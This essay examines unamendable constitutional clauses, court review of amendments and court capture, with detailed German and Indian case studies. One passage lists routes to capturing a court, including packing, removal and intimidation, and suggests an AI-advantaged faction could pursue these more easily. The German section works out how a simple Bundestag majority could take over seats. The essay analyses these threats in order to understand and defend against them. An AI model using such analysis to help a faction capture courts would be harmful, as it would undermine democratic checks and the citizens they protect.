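# Unamendable constitutional provisions, court review of amendments, and the capture of courts

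## What an unamendable provision is and who enforces it

An unamendable provision, or eternity clause, is a constitutional rule that no amendment may lawfully change, however large the majority supporting it. Norway has had one since 1814. France adopted one in 1884 to prevent a return to monarchy, and Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution forbids amendments that affect the principles of democracy and human dignity. India's constitution has no such article, but since 1973 its Supreme Court has held that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's essential features, which lawyers call the basic structure doctrine.

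An unamendable provision is a constitutional rule that cannot be changed even by a majority large enough to change most other constitutional rules. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments*, a guide to constitutional design, warns that even consensus in parliament with strong popular support may not be enough to alter the protected text. In many countries, a court decides whether an amendment violates the provision, so anyone who wants to remove the protected rule has a reason to seek control of the court.

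### How legislatures and voters amend a constitution

An ordinary law usually needs more votes for it than against it. A constitutional amendment usually needs more: two-thirds or three-fifths of the members of parliament, the consent of a second chamber, a referendum, a second vote after an election, or some mixture of these. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, give the usual reason for these requirements, which is to protect the constitution from political volatility and temporary majorities. Without them, a party that narrowly won one election could rewrite the rules for the next. A supermajority requirement normally forces it to win over some of its opponents first.

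Supermajority rules can block an amendment, but only until its supporters have enough votes. In the Czech Republic an amendment needs a three-fifths majority in both houses. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a survey of amendment rules around the world, describes a Czech proposal for a constitutional right to use firearms in defence of the state, which fell seven votes short in the Senate. The Social Democrats, who had helped to block it, then shrank from twenty-five Senate seats to three, and a second gun-rights amendment passed both houses in 2021. A party can also win a supermajority of seats without a supermajority of the vote, as Fidesz did in Hungary in 2010, when it took more than two-thirds of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote.

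Referendums have a different weakness, because a national majority can outvote a minority that the constitution is supposed to protect. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* notes that some federations therefore also require majorities in most of their regions. Australia requires a majority in four of its six states as well as a national one. In 1977 a proposal on the timing of Senate elections won 62 per cent of the national vote but failed because it carried only three states.

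Politicians can also follow an amendment procedure while defeating its purpose. Luxembourg used to require an election between the first and second votes on an amendment, so that voters could have a say. But before each scheduled dissolution, its parliament declared that it intended to revise the constitution, often listing many articles, so almost every new parliament could amend it. Luxembourg dropped the election requirement in 2003.

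These rules rest on a distinction between constituent power and amending power. Constituent power is the authority, usually attributed to the people, to make a new constitution. Amending power is the authority a constitution gives to a parliament, or to parliament and voters, to change its text. American revolutionaries worked out both in practice. Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution left changes to a new convention, which would act for the people as the makers of the constitution. In the same year, Delaware and Maryland let their legislatures make amendments under stricter rules than those for ordinary laws.

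In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that legislators draw their power from the constitution, so if they change its foundations they destroy the basis of their own authority. Courts that strike down amendments tend to argue similarly that parliament's power to amend the constitution is delegated and does not include a power to replace it. Democratic theorists have long disputed whether unelected judges should decide where amendment ends and replacement begins.

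### Unamendable or merely difficult

Article V of the United States Constitution guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it. Because a state can consent, the rule is very hard to change but not strictly unamendable. Albert (2023), in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution*, argues that the whole document is nonetheless impossible to amend at present, because polarised parties cannot assemble two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states for any amendment. He calls this constructive unamendability and expects it to be temporary. A century ago, Americans amended the Constitution four times in less than a decade. An eternity clause, by contrast, still forbids amendment when political conditions change.

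Governments have overcome rules that were very hard to amend by changing who voted on them. South Africa's founding statute of 1909 protected the voting rights of non-white men in the Cape Province, and repeal required two-thirds of both houses of parliament sitting together. In the 1950s the government lacked the votes, so it enlarged the Senate, filled the new seats with supporters, and got its two-thirds majority.

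### Where the clauses came from and how common they are

Several American states wrote unamendable rules into their constitutions in 1776 and 1777. Delaware's constitution barred amendments to its declaration of rights, its ban on importing slaves and its two-chamber legislature. Norway's clause, which the constituent assembly added as its last act in 1814, is the oldest still in force. It bars amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit", which is broad enough to leave a great deal of discretion to whoever interprets it.

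The French clause was far narrower. In 1884, after more than a decade of quarrels with the monarchists, the republicans who had won control of the Third Republic used an ordinary amendment to add one sentence: "The republican form of the government shall not be subject to revision." This was the first time anyone had added such a clause to an existing constitution. Later French constitutions kept it, and France's former colonies in Africa copied it.

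Two waves of unamendable provisions followed, one after the Second World War, when West Germany and many of the German states adopted them in reaction to the Nazi takeover, and one after 1989 in the formerly communist countries. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions written since 1789 and found that 212 of them, a little over a quarter, contain or once contained an unamendable provision. Many of those constitutions are no longer in force. At the end of 2015, one in three of the constitutions in force in Europe and formerly communist Central Asia (19 of 57) had such a provision.

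Garoupa and Botelho studied 37 countries in and around the European Union and found no trade-off between demanding amendment procedures and bans on amending certain subjects. Germany has both kinds of limit, and Denmark has little of either.

### Written limits and limits that judges find

Albert separates codified unamendability, where the constitution's text names what nobody may change, from interpretive unamendability, where an authoritative interpreter, usually a court, concludes that some things are unamendable although the text does not list them. India is the best-known example of the second kind. Colombia is another, because its Constitutional Court lets Congress reform the constitution but not replace it. Garoupa and Botelho count Brazil and Italy among the countries that have written unamendable clauses and also recognise unwritten limits on amendment.

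Judges can cite a written clause when politicians accuse them of inventing the rule. If the wording is general, however, the clause leaves judges to decide much of what it prohibits.

### Checking the steps and checking the content

A court can review an amendment in two ways. In procedural review, it checks whether the amendment went through the required steps and won the required majorities. In substantive review, it checks whether the amendment's content stays within the limits on the amending power.

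Albert, Nakashidze and Olcay (2019), in *The Formalist Resistance to Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, rank the cases by how strong a legal basis judges have for striking down an amendment. Greece forbids a new amendment within five years of the last one, so a court reviewing an amendment made three years after the previous one would need to check little more than the dates. South Africa's present constitution has three amendment procedures of rising difficulty, and parliament may change the hardest only by using that same procedure. If parliament used the easiest one instead, a court could strike down the change by citing the text.

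Czech judges faced a harder question in 2009. Their constitution forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. When parliament passed a constitutional act cutting short the lower house's term, the Constitutional Court annulled it, reasoning that regular terms of office are among those requirements. The court may have been right, but the clause does not settle the question, and a sincere democrat could think that an early election does democracy no harm. The Indian case is harder still, because the judges there had no unamendable clause to interpret.

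Such rulings are no longer rare. Michael Hein, a political scientist at Göttingen, collected 153 decisions by European courts between 1945 and 2016 on whether amendments were constitutional. Yet Albert and colleagues argue that the practice is not a worldwide norm, and they describe France, Georgia and Turkey as countries that reject substantive review. France has kept a clause protecting its republican form of government since the nineteenth century, but no court will annul an amendment for breaching it, so the clause binds only as far as politicians and voters treat it as binding.

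Turkey shows that courts can shift the line between reviewing an amendment's procedure and reviewing its content. The Turkish constitution allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for procedure. The judges have nevertheless annulled amendments that conflicted with the unamendable articles, reasoning that proposing a forbidden amendment is itself a procedural defect. Depending on how determined they are, courts can use the distinction between procedure and content to expand their powers or to avoid a conflict.

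### The two-step problem

Suppose Article 10 of a constitution limits the president to two terms and Article 200 forbids any amendment of Article 10, but nothing forbids amending Article 200. The president's party has the votes for an ordinary amendment, so it first repeals Article 200 and then changes Article 10 to let the president run for a third term. Each step, taken alone, follows the written rules.

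Portuguese politicians did something close to this. Their constitution of 1976, written after a left-wing revolution, listed some fifteen unamendable principles, among them collective ownership of the main means of production. By the time Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986, that commitment had become a burden. Parliament amended the list itself, replacing collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. Few people would object to that change, but the same technique works on a clause that protects elections.

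Israel's Basic Law on Jerusalem, one of the statutes that serve as the country's constitution, forbids transferring authority over the city to a foreign body. Changing that rule takes the votes of 80 of the 120 members of parliament, but *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* points out that the article that sets the 80-vote requirement can be changed with only 61.

A majority might try to get around an unamendable provision by first repealing the clause that protects it. Drafters can prohibit this by making the protecting clause unamendable too, as Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution does with the clause protecting its rights guarantees. Judges can also prohibit it by ruling that a change the constitution forbids remains forbidden when made in two steps. Either way, someone still has to stop a majority that ignores the prohibition.

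### Who enforces the limit

A limit on amendments binds only if a body with authority declares a breach, that body is independent of the people who committed it, and officials obey the ruling. Each condition can fail separately. A court may lack the power to hear the case, or it may have the power but be filled with the president's allies. An independent court may rule that the president cannot run, but because it has no police force to enforce the ruling, the election commission may print the president's name on the ballot anyway.

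Slovakia's Constitutional Court lost the power to review constitutional amendments less than two years after using it to strike one down. In 2014 parliament amended the constitution to require security clearance of new and sitting judges. The court struck the amendment down in January 2019, holding that judicial independence belongs to an unwritten core of the constitution. Garoupa and Botelho call it the first European ruling to enforce an implicit limit of this kind. In December 2020 parliament amended the constitution again to remove this power, with 91 of 150 votes, one more than it needed. A bribery scandal had just discredited much of the judiciary, which gave the reformers a respectable argument, as supporters of measures that weaken courts often have.

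The second condition can depend on a single judge's vote. On 1 January 2024 Israel's Supreme Court voted eight to seven to annul a Basic Law amendment that had curbed the court's own powers.

*Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) observes that captured courts have weakened confidence in constitutional review, and that some people now look to eternity clauses for a stronger barrier. This hope is somewhat circular, because a clause enforced by a court is no safer than the court. The rules that govern the court, such as the number of seats or the retirement age, can often be changed by ordinary amendment or even ordinary legislation, so the two-step problem recurs with the judges in place of Article 200.

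### Routes to control of a court

Court packing means changing the number of judges, or when they leave, in order to change how a court decides. The arithmetic is easy. A government that faces a nine-member court split seven to two against it can create six seats, fill them, and win eight to seven. Packing is one way among several to reach court capture, a state in which a court reliably serves one faction:

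- Adding seats: the legislature enlarges the court and the governing party fills the new places.
- Lowering the retirement age: older judges leave at once and the government names their successors.
- Changing who appoints: the government gains control of the selecting body, as Israel's coalition proposed in 2023.
- Refusing to seat judges: a president declines to swear in judges whom an earlier parliament chose, and keeps the places for others.
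- Narrowing jurisdiction: the judges keep their posts and lose the cases that matter, as in Slovakia.
- Removal: the legislature dismisses judges before their terms end, with or without a lawful ground.
- Intimidation: threats, smears, prosecutions or surveillance push judges to resign or to rule as the faction wishes.

A captured court can be more useful to a faction than no court. It can let a forbidden amendment pass, and it can also declare that what the constitution forbids is lawful, which gives the government a ruling to cite against its critics. Scholars use the term "abusive judicial review" for rulings that help those in power weaken democracy, often in the language of rights.

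Each of these routes requires votes in the legislature, lawyers, information about the judges, and people willing to carry out orders. An AI-advantaged faction is a political group whose access to AI far exceeds that of its rivals and of the institutions meant to check it. Such a faction might obtain some of these resources more easily, and might need fewer willing people. The question is under what conditions judges have upheld a constitutional limit against politicians who could choose, remove or frighten them, and whether those conditions would last against such a faction.

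## Germany: a written limit and a court partly protected since 2024

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states (Länder), the states' share in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people, and binds the legislature to the constitution and the executive and courts to the law. Any other amendment requires the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) decides whether an amendment violates Article 79(3), but until December 2024 an ordinary statute could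 have doubled the number of its judges.

### Why the drafters wrote the clause, and the ways around it

The Weimar constitution of 1919 let two-thirds of parliament change anything in it. In March 1933 the Reichstag used this power to pass the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, letting Hitler's cabinet make laws alone, even laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers packed the building. But the vote met the two-thirds requirement, so civil servants and judges could tell themselves that the new regime was legal. The drafters of 1949 wanted to remove that excuse. Article 79(3) would have made the Enabling Act plainly illegal, and known to be so by the officials who obeyed it, though it could not have stopped the stormtroopers.

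Article 79(3) is not among the rules it protects, so the two-step problem arises here too. A strict reader could conclude that the drafters would have protected the clause explicitly if they had wanted to. Most German constitutional lawyers still think that parliament may not delete it. No majority has tried, and the court has never had to decide the question.

Article 146 provides a lawful way to replace the Basic Law, which lapses on the day that a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The article dates from when West German politicians expected the Basic Law to be provisional. In the 1949 preamble to the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, they described it as an order "for a transitional period", made also on behalf of the Germans who could not take part. West German voters never approved it in a referendum. The Parliamentary Council, which drafted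 the text, adopted it on 8 May 1949, and the parliaments of more than two-thirds of the states then ratified it, according to the promulgation notice in the council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). In 1990 a citizens' group campaigned for a new all-German constitution, but East Germany joined under the existing one, and parliament reworded Article 146 but kept it.

Article 146 sets out no procedure, leaving open who may call a constituent assembly and whether voters must approve the result. A majority that wanted to escape Article 79(3) could therefore hold a referendum on a new constitution and claim to act for the people. Its opponents would have to argue that the people had not decided "freely", for instance because the government had closed opposition newspapers, and they would need judges willing to agree.

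### Wiretapping without notice, 1970

The first serious test concerned surveillance. The Western Allies had controlled the interception of mail and telephone calls in West Germany since the war, and they kept this power after the occupation ended in 1955, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). In 1968, as part of a package of emergency laws, parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of communications. Under the change, according to the weekly newspaper Jungle World, the state need not tell people that it has monitored them, and a special panel reviews the surveillance in place of the courts.

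The state government of Hesse asked the Constitutional Court to annul the amendment, and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim also filed complaints. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Wiretapping Judgment* (1970), Hesse argued that the amendment violated human dignity, the separation of powers, and the rule-of-law principle that every exercise of state power should be open to legal challenge, which people cannot bring if they never learn that the police listened to them.

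The judges upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) does not stop parliament from modifying even basic principles, provided that the change fits the constitutional system as a whole. They read the amendment in light of the rest of the constitution as letting the state withhold notice only where giving it would endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The surveillance statute went further and banned notification even when it would do no harm. According to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the court annulled the ban in those cases and dismissed the remaining claims.

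Three judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp, would have annulled the amendment itself. They were the first judges to use a new right to publish dissents. In their *Dissenting Opinion* (1970), they argued that the majority should have tested the amendment as parliament wrote it. A court can often save an ordinary statute by choosing the reading that fits the constitution, but this case concerned whether a piece of constitutional text was valid at all. In their view, the amendment's words plainly allowed a law under which nobody would ever receive notice. If judges rewrite an amendment to make it harmless before testing it, it is hard to see how any amendment could fail.

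### Listening devices in homes, 2004

The same disagreement returned a generation later. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, so that police could bug private homes to investigate serious crime. The conservative CDU/CSU, the social democratic SPD and the liberal FDP had jointly proposed the change after a long public dispute over what critics called the "major eavesdropping". Those who challenged the amendment in court included a former federal justice minister.

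Under the new text, police need specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime listed in a statute. The suspect must be presumed to be in the home, and other methods of investigation must be hopeless or disproportionately difficult. A panel of three judges must issue a time-limited warrant, though a single judge may do so in an emergency.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) held that the amendment permitting bugging complies with Article 79(3). The judges reasoned that human dignity includes a core of private life, such as talk with a spouse about feelings or beliefs, which the state may never invade, however serious the crime. Some bugging would invade that core, but bugging as such does not violate dignity, because a conversation about a crime already committed falls outside the core. The amendment contains no rule protecting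 the core. The majority held that it did not need one, because whoever amends a basic right need not repeat the other constitutional rules that continue to apply. Read together with the guarantee of dignity, the amendment authorises only statutes that keep the police out of the core.

The statute passed under the amendment did not meet that standard. The judges ordered parliament to fix it by 30 June 2005. They also required the police to stop listening and delete the recording if an intimate conversation began unexpectedly.

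The majority in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004) called Article 79(3) "an exceptional provision which must be narrowly construed", in Tony Weir's translation. Parliament may limit or even abolish basic rights by amendment, as long as it leaves the principles in Articles 1 and 20 intact.

Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented on the amendment. They argued that the police can only find out whether people in a home are discussing a robbery or their marriage by listening, and by then they may already have invaded the core. They also revived the argument from 1970 that Article 79(3) protects the principles in the constitution's own text, and that judges cannot repair a text that breaches it by adding limits parliament left out. They cited the 1970 dissenters' warning that the clause exists to stop the gradual dismantling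 of rights long before the rule of law has collapsed, and wrote that it was now time "not to resist the beginnings, but to resist a bitter ending".

The complainants won much of what they wanted in practice, because the police could no longer record whatever they heard in a suspect's bedroom. But this protection comes from the judges' interpretation, and the text of Article 13(3) still does not protect intimate conversations. A differently composed court could abandon the interpretation without anyone amending the constitution. This is a drawback of the majority's method for a country worried about court capture, although neither dissent put it in those terms.

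### The Lisbon judgment, 2009

Five years later the court used Article 79(3) against a different danger, that parliament might give its powers away. The Lisbon Treaty gave the European Union more powers, and Article 23 of the Basic Law subjects such transfers to the limits in Article 79(3). A conservative member of the Bundestag and the Left party's parliamentary group were among those who challenged Germany's approval of the treaty.

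The judges started from the right to vote. They reasoned that a vote for the Bundestag means little if the Bundestag no longer decides anything important, so the principle of democracy, which Article 79(3) protects, requires the Bundestag to keep substantial powers. The court said it would closely watch transfers of power to the EU in criminal law, the use of force by police and army, taxing and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and religion. It also claimed the power to declare an EU measure inapplicable in Germany if it violated the constitution's protected identity.

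The court upheld the treaty but, as in 1970 and 2004, ruled against an ordinary statute. The judges held that the statute gave parliament too little say over later extensions of European powers, and ratification had to wait until parliament replaced it.

In the same judgment, the court held that Germany could not join a European federal state by amending the Basic Law, because the people had never authorised parliament to give up the constitution's identity. Only the people could take that step, by adopting a new constitution under Article 146. The judges left open whether even a new constitution would have to respect human dignity, freedom and equality.

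### Why the court has never annulled an amendment

The Constitutional Court has never annulled a federal amendment under Article 79(3). Besides its rulings in the surveillance cases, it upheld an amendment in 1991 that protected the results of land seizures under Soviet occupation and another in 1996 that cut back the right to asylum.

One explanation is deterrence. If ministry lawyers drop or soften every draft that would breach the clause, the court has nothing to annul. The 1998 amendment to Article 13 gives this some support, because it contains many safeguards and the judges relied on them when they upheld it. But its sponsors may have added the safeguards to win votes. Late in the process, parliament also barred the police from recording conversations with people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers, but it put that rule in the statute and gave family conversations even weaker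 protection. A legislature that feared Article 79(3) would have put such rules in the amendment.

The evidence for a narrow reading is firmer, because the judges announced one. They have said that parliament may modify the protected principles for good reason, and they have read safeguards into amendments that lacked them. A court that does both can uphold almost any amendment that has a respectable purpose.

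Neither explanation has been tested on the case the drafters wrote the clause for. Germany has passed more than sixty amending laws since 1949, and each needed two-thirds of both chambers, which in practice meant agreement among parties that accept democracy. No party hostile to democracy has come near that majority. How the judges would treat an openly authoritarian amendment is therefore a guess, though the text of Article 79(3) would give them much stronger support for striking it down than it did in the surveillance cases.

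### What the 2024 amendment put into the constitution

The Basic Law of 1949 protected democracy even from two-thirds majorities, but it originally left the rules for the court that guards democracy largely to ordinary statute, which a simple majority could change. It provided that the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half the judges, while parliament set the number of judges and their terms in the Federal Constitutional Court Act.

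In September 2024 the SPD, the CDU/CSU, the Greens, the FDP and one independent member proposed to move the main rules on the court into the constitution. Their bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), rewrote the two articles on the court. The sponsors cited attacks on constitutional courts elsewhere in Europe. The justice minister had already sent two drafts to the court for comment, and all its judges adopted an opinion on them on 11 September, according to a press release from the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2024).

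Article 93 now declares the court independent of all other constitutional bodies. It fixes the court at two panels, called senates, of eight judges each, so a government can no longer use a statute to create a third senate or add friendly judges to an existing one. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of every senate, and no judge may sit in a parliament or government.

Judges serve for twelve years or until the end of the month in which they turn 68, whichever comes first. Under the old rules, a simple majority could have lowered the age limit and removed the older judges. Judges cannot serve a second term, so they have no reason to please politicians in the hope of reappointment. A judge whose term ends stays until a successor takes over, so the court can keep working if the parties cannot agree on a name. The court also writes its own rules of procedure, a power that previously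 came from statute.

Article 94 lists the kinds of case the court hears. The amendment did not change that list, but it added a sentence that binds all federal and state constitutional bodies, courts and authorities to the court's decisions. Parliament could previously have weakened that duty by changing a statute, but now it needs a constitutional amendment.

Finally, Article 93 addresses deadlock by allowing a statute to let one chamber fill a seat when the other fails to. A second bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), sets out the details. When the term of a judge elected by the Bundestag ends, the Bundestag has two months to choose a successor. If it fails, the Constitutional Court proposes candidates, which should take about a month. The court may do so even if the Bundestag does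 not request them. The Bundestag then has three more months to elect someone and need not choose any of the court's candidates. After that, the seat goes to the first person either chamber elects. The new judge still counts as the Bundestag's choice, so the right to fill the seat returns to the Bundestag next time.

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December 2024 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024), and the Bundesrat approved it the next day. The parties had reason to hurry. The legal scholar Kathrin Hamenstädt notes in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had lost a confidence vote in the Bundestag three days before it passed the amendment, and a new election could have deprived the sponsors of their two-thirds majority.

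### What stayed in ordinary law

The 2024 amendment left the most important rule about the court out of the constitution. Both chambers elect judges by two-thirds majorities, so the larger parties have to agree on candidates their opponents can tolerate. The two-thirds requirement is still only in the Constitutional Court Act, so a simple majority can repeal it.

The sponsors deliberately left the two-thirds threshold for electing judges in ordinary law. In the legal affairs committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2024), the CDU/CSU argued that an entrenched threshold could also serve a party that wanted to block every appointment, and that the substitute election would solve only part of that problem. If a hostile party held a third of the seats in both chambers, neither could elect anyone. With the threshold in ordinary law, a simple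 majority can lower it and keep the court staffed. But a majority that wanted to capture the court could also lower the threshold, and might well cite a blockade as its reason.

One available compromise was to require the Bundesrat's consent for any change to the Constitutional Court Act, so that a majority in the Bundestag could not act without the state governments. A draft resolution for the Bundesrat (2024) called for this in September 2024. The Greens told the committee that they would have wanted the requirement at least for changes to the election procedure. The SPD replied that the parties had discussed the idea at length and considered it unnecessary for now, though they might return to it. Leaving it out looks like a mistake, since the requirement would have preserved a way out of deadlock and made it harder to abuse.

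The far-right AfD voted against both bills. It objected that the substitute election would let the other parties bypass any group holding more than a third of the seats, and so exclude that group's voters. This describes the mechanism fairly, and a party could dislike it without being hostile to the court. The AfD also proposed public hearings for candidates and written reasons whenever the court declines to hear a complaint. The CDU/CSU and the Greens replied that compulsory reasons would paralyse the court, but a simple majority could still impose them.

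### What each majority could do now

The February 2025 election gave the CDU/CSU 208 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, the AfD 152, the SPD 120, the Greens 85, the Left 64, and the SSW, a party of the Danish minority, one. The table assumes that every member votes. Absences lower the number needed to pass an ordinary law or elect a judge, though a judge always needs at least 316 votes in the Bundestag.

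| Action in the Bundestag | Seats needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the court to review a law or an amendment | 158 | The AfD is six short; the Greens and the Left together are nine short |
| Block an amendment or a judge's election | 211 | The CDU/CSU is three short; the AfD and the Left together have 216 |
| Pass an ordinary law | 316 | The CDU/CSU has 328 with the SPD, or 360 with the AfD |
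| Amend the constitution or elect a judge | 420 | The CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens have 413, or 477 with the Left |

A simple majority in the Bundestag could first cut the threshold for electing judges from two-thirds to one-half. The Bundesrat could object, but 316 members of the Bundestag could override the objection unless two-thirds of the Bundesrat backed it. The majority could then fill the Bundestag's seats, four in each senate, as they fell vacant. Four loyal judges in a senate may be enough to protect every law the government passed, because under the Constitutional Court Act a senate that splits four to four cannot find a breach of the constitution. If the Bundesrat kept its own two-thirds rule and could not agree on candidates, the substitute election would let the Bundestag's majority take some of those seats too.

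The amendment slows this plan down. The Bundestag elects eight judges for twelve years each, so if the terms are evenly spaced, a majority that lasts one four-year parliament fills two or three seats. An impatient majority could instead change how the court decides, for example by requiring six of a senate's eight judges to agree before it annuls a law. The sitting judges could strike down such a statute, and the new guarantee of independence in Article 93 gives them better grounds for doing so.

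A blocking third in the Bundestag can reject other parties' candidates for the court and trade its votes for a say in the nominations, though it cannot elect judges by itself. No party holds a third of the current Bundestag alone, but the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens together are seven votes short of two-thirds, and a 2018 CDU party resolution rules out cooperation with both the AfD and the Left. In July 2025 the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD had to call off a vote on three judges. The Bundesrat can resolve a deadlock only with a two-thirds majority of its own. Each state casts its votes there as a block and an abstention counts as a no, so state governments with 24 of the 69 votes can stop an election.

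A two-thirds majority in each chamber could undo everything parliament did in 2024, as the FDP pointed out in the committee's report. Such majorities could enlarge the senates, shorten the judges' terms or take cases away from the court. In their official reasons for the Bundestag bill, the sponsors wrote that Article 79(3) now shields the rules on the court from simple majorities. They must have meant Article 79(2), which sets the two-thirds requirement.

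### Would Article 79(3) protect the court itself?

Some argue that parliament may reorganise constitutional review but may not destroy it, whether by closing the court or by packing it. They start from Articles 1 and 20, which bind the legislature to basic rights and to the constitution. If nobody can enforce that duty, it is little more than advice, which is roughly the position the drafters wanted to leave behind. Article 20 also assigns judicial power to separate bodies, and a court is not really separate if the government has filled it with its own people.

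Sceptics answer that Article 79(3) does not mention Articles 93 and 94, where the court appears. They can also point to the Netherlands, a democracy whose courts may not review whether acts of parliament comply with the constitution. The German court's precedents also support the sceptics. Its judges have insisted on reading the clause narrowly, and in 1970 the majority allowed parliament to replace the courts with its own panel in surveillance cases.

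Abolishing the court without replacing it would probably breach Article 79(3) even on a narrow reading, because no one could then enforce human dignity against parliament, but moving its work to another independent court probably would not be a breach. Packing is the hardest case because nothing in Article 1 or 20 requires sixteen judges, and parliament could plausibly cite workload to justify an amendment adding eight seats. The judges would have to infer the amendment's purpose from the circumstances. The court upheld the amendments of 1968 and 1998 by reading limits into the surveillance powers they granted, but that method would not work here because no interpretation could remove the eight new judges.

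A state government or 158 members of the Bundestag would have to bring the case at once and ask for a temporary order to keep the new seats empty. If the new judges took office first, they would help decide whether their own appointments were lawful.

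## India: a limit made by judges and defended against Parliament

Unlike German judges, Indian judges have annulled several amendments, even though India's constitution has no written eternity clause. Article 368 of the 1950 constitution lets Parliament amend the text if, in each house, more than half of all members and two-thirds of those voting agree. Some changes, such as those to the powers of the states or the higher courts, also need the consent of half the state legislatures. When the Supreme Court found a limit on this power, the government it was limiting could choose the next Chief Justice.

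### Golaknath, 1967

The dispute over Parliament's power to amend the constitution began with land reform. After independence, the Indian states broke up large estates, and landowners sued under Part III of the constitution, which lists the fundamental rights and then included a right to property. In 1951 Parliament responded by amending the constitution to add the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that courts may not strike down for violating those rights. Landowners argued that an amendment was itself a "law" under Article 13(2), which forbids the state to make any law that takes away or abridges a fundamental right. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1951 and again in 1964.

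The Golaknath family owned about 500 acres in Punjab, and a 1953 state law let each owner keep only thirty. In *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. Vs. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), the Supreme Court of India reversed the earlier rulings by six votes to five. Chief Justice Subba Rao and four colleagues reasoned that Article 368 sets out only a procedure for amendment. They thought the power to amend comes from Parliament's general authority to make laws, so an amendment is a law and must respect Part III. Justice Hidayatullah, who supplied the sixth vote, disagreed about the source of the power but agreed that Article 13(2) covered amendments.

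The family still lost, because Subba Rao's group applied the new rule only to future amendments, a technique borrowed from American courts, to avoid the chaos of undoing sixteen years of land reform. They left open whether Parliament could destroy the constitution's "fundamental structure", and suggested that Parliament could call a constituent assembly if it had to cut back fundamental rights.

Golaknath protected too much because it barred Parliament from reducing any fundamental right, including a landlord's right to his land. It also left unclear whether Parliament could abolish elections, which Part III does not mention.

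### Kesavananda Bharati, 1973

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in 1971 after campaigning against poverty and against the courts that had blocked her bank nationalisation. Parliament then passed four amendments that the Supreme Court later reviewed together:

- The 24th declared that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution and that Article 13 does not apply to amendments.
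- The 25th added Article 31C, which shielded laws for redistributing wealth from challenges based on equality, property and certain freedoms. If a legislature declared that a law served this purpose, no court could ask whether it did.
- The 26th ended the payments and privileges of India's former princes.
- The 29th put two land reform laws from the state of Kerala into the Ninth Schedule.

In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala sued to protect its land. Thirteen judges, the largest bench in the history of the Supreme Court of India, heard the case over 68 days. Chief Justice Sikri recorded the government lawyers' claim that Parliament could use Article 368 to abolish free speech and set up one-party rule, so long as it did not repeal the constitution altogether. The lawyers may have been right about the text, but it was an unwise argument to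 make in court.

On 24 April 1973 the court ruled by seven to six that Parliament may not alter the constitution's basic structure, but the seven disagreed on why. Sikri and five others found implied limits on the amending power, which protected at least the core of the fundamental rights. The six dissenting judges found no such limits. Justice Hans Raj Khanna, whose vote decided the case, also rejected implied limits and thought Parliament could amend any fundamental right. But he read a limit into the word "amendment". He reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it while keeping it, so Parliament cannot use the amending power to abolish the constitution's basic framework.

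Khanna therefore gave each side a majority on one question. He joined the six dissenters in holding that Parliament could amend the fundamental rights, which overruled Golaknath, and joined Sikri's group in holding that it could not alter the basic structure. Nine judges, including two of the dissenters, signed a one-page summary to this effect, and four refused. The eleven separate opinions run to about 420,000 words, according to Conventus Law (2019), and lawyers still argue about exactly what the majority decided.

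The government won most of what it asked for. The court upheld the 24th and 29th amendments and nearly all of the 25th, striking down only the sentence in Article 31C that stopped courts from checking a legislature's declaration.

The argument came from Germany through the scholar Dietrich Conrad, who lectured on the Weimar constitution at Banaras Hindu University in the 1960s. He asked whether a ruling party that saw its majority shrinking could use Article 368 to give the amending power to the president, who would act on the prime minister's advice. In Golaknath, one of the landowners' lawyers read from the lecture, and Khanna quoted Conrad with approval six years later.

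### How judges decide what is basic

Judges first ask whether the principle at stake belongs to the basic structure. There is no official list, and judges in the 1973 majority offered several different ones. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Justices Hegde and Mukherjea left out secularism and federalism and added national unity and the duty to build a welfare state. Later benches have recognised about twenty features, including judicial review, free and fair elections and judicial independence. In 1975 Justice Y. V. Chandrachud proposed that judges decide by looking at a feature's place in the constitutional scheme, its purpose, and what would happen to the constitution without it.

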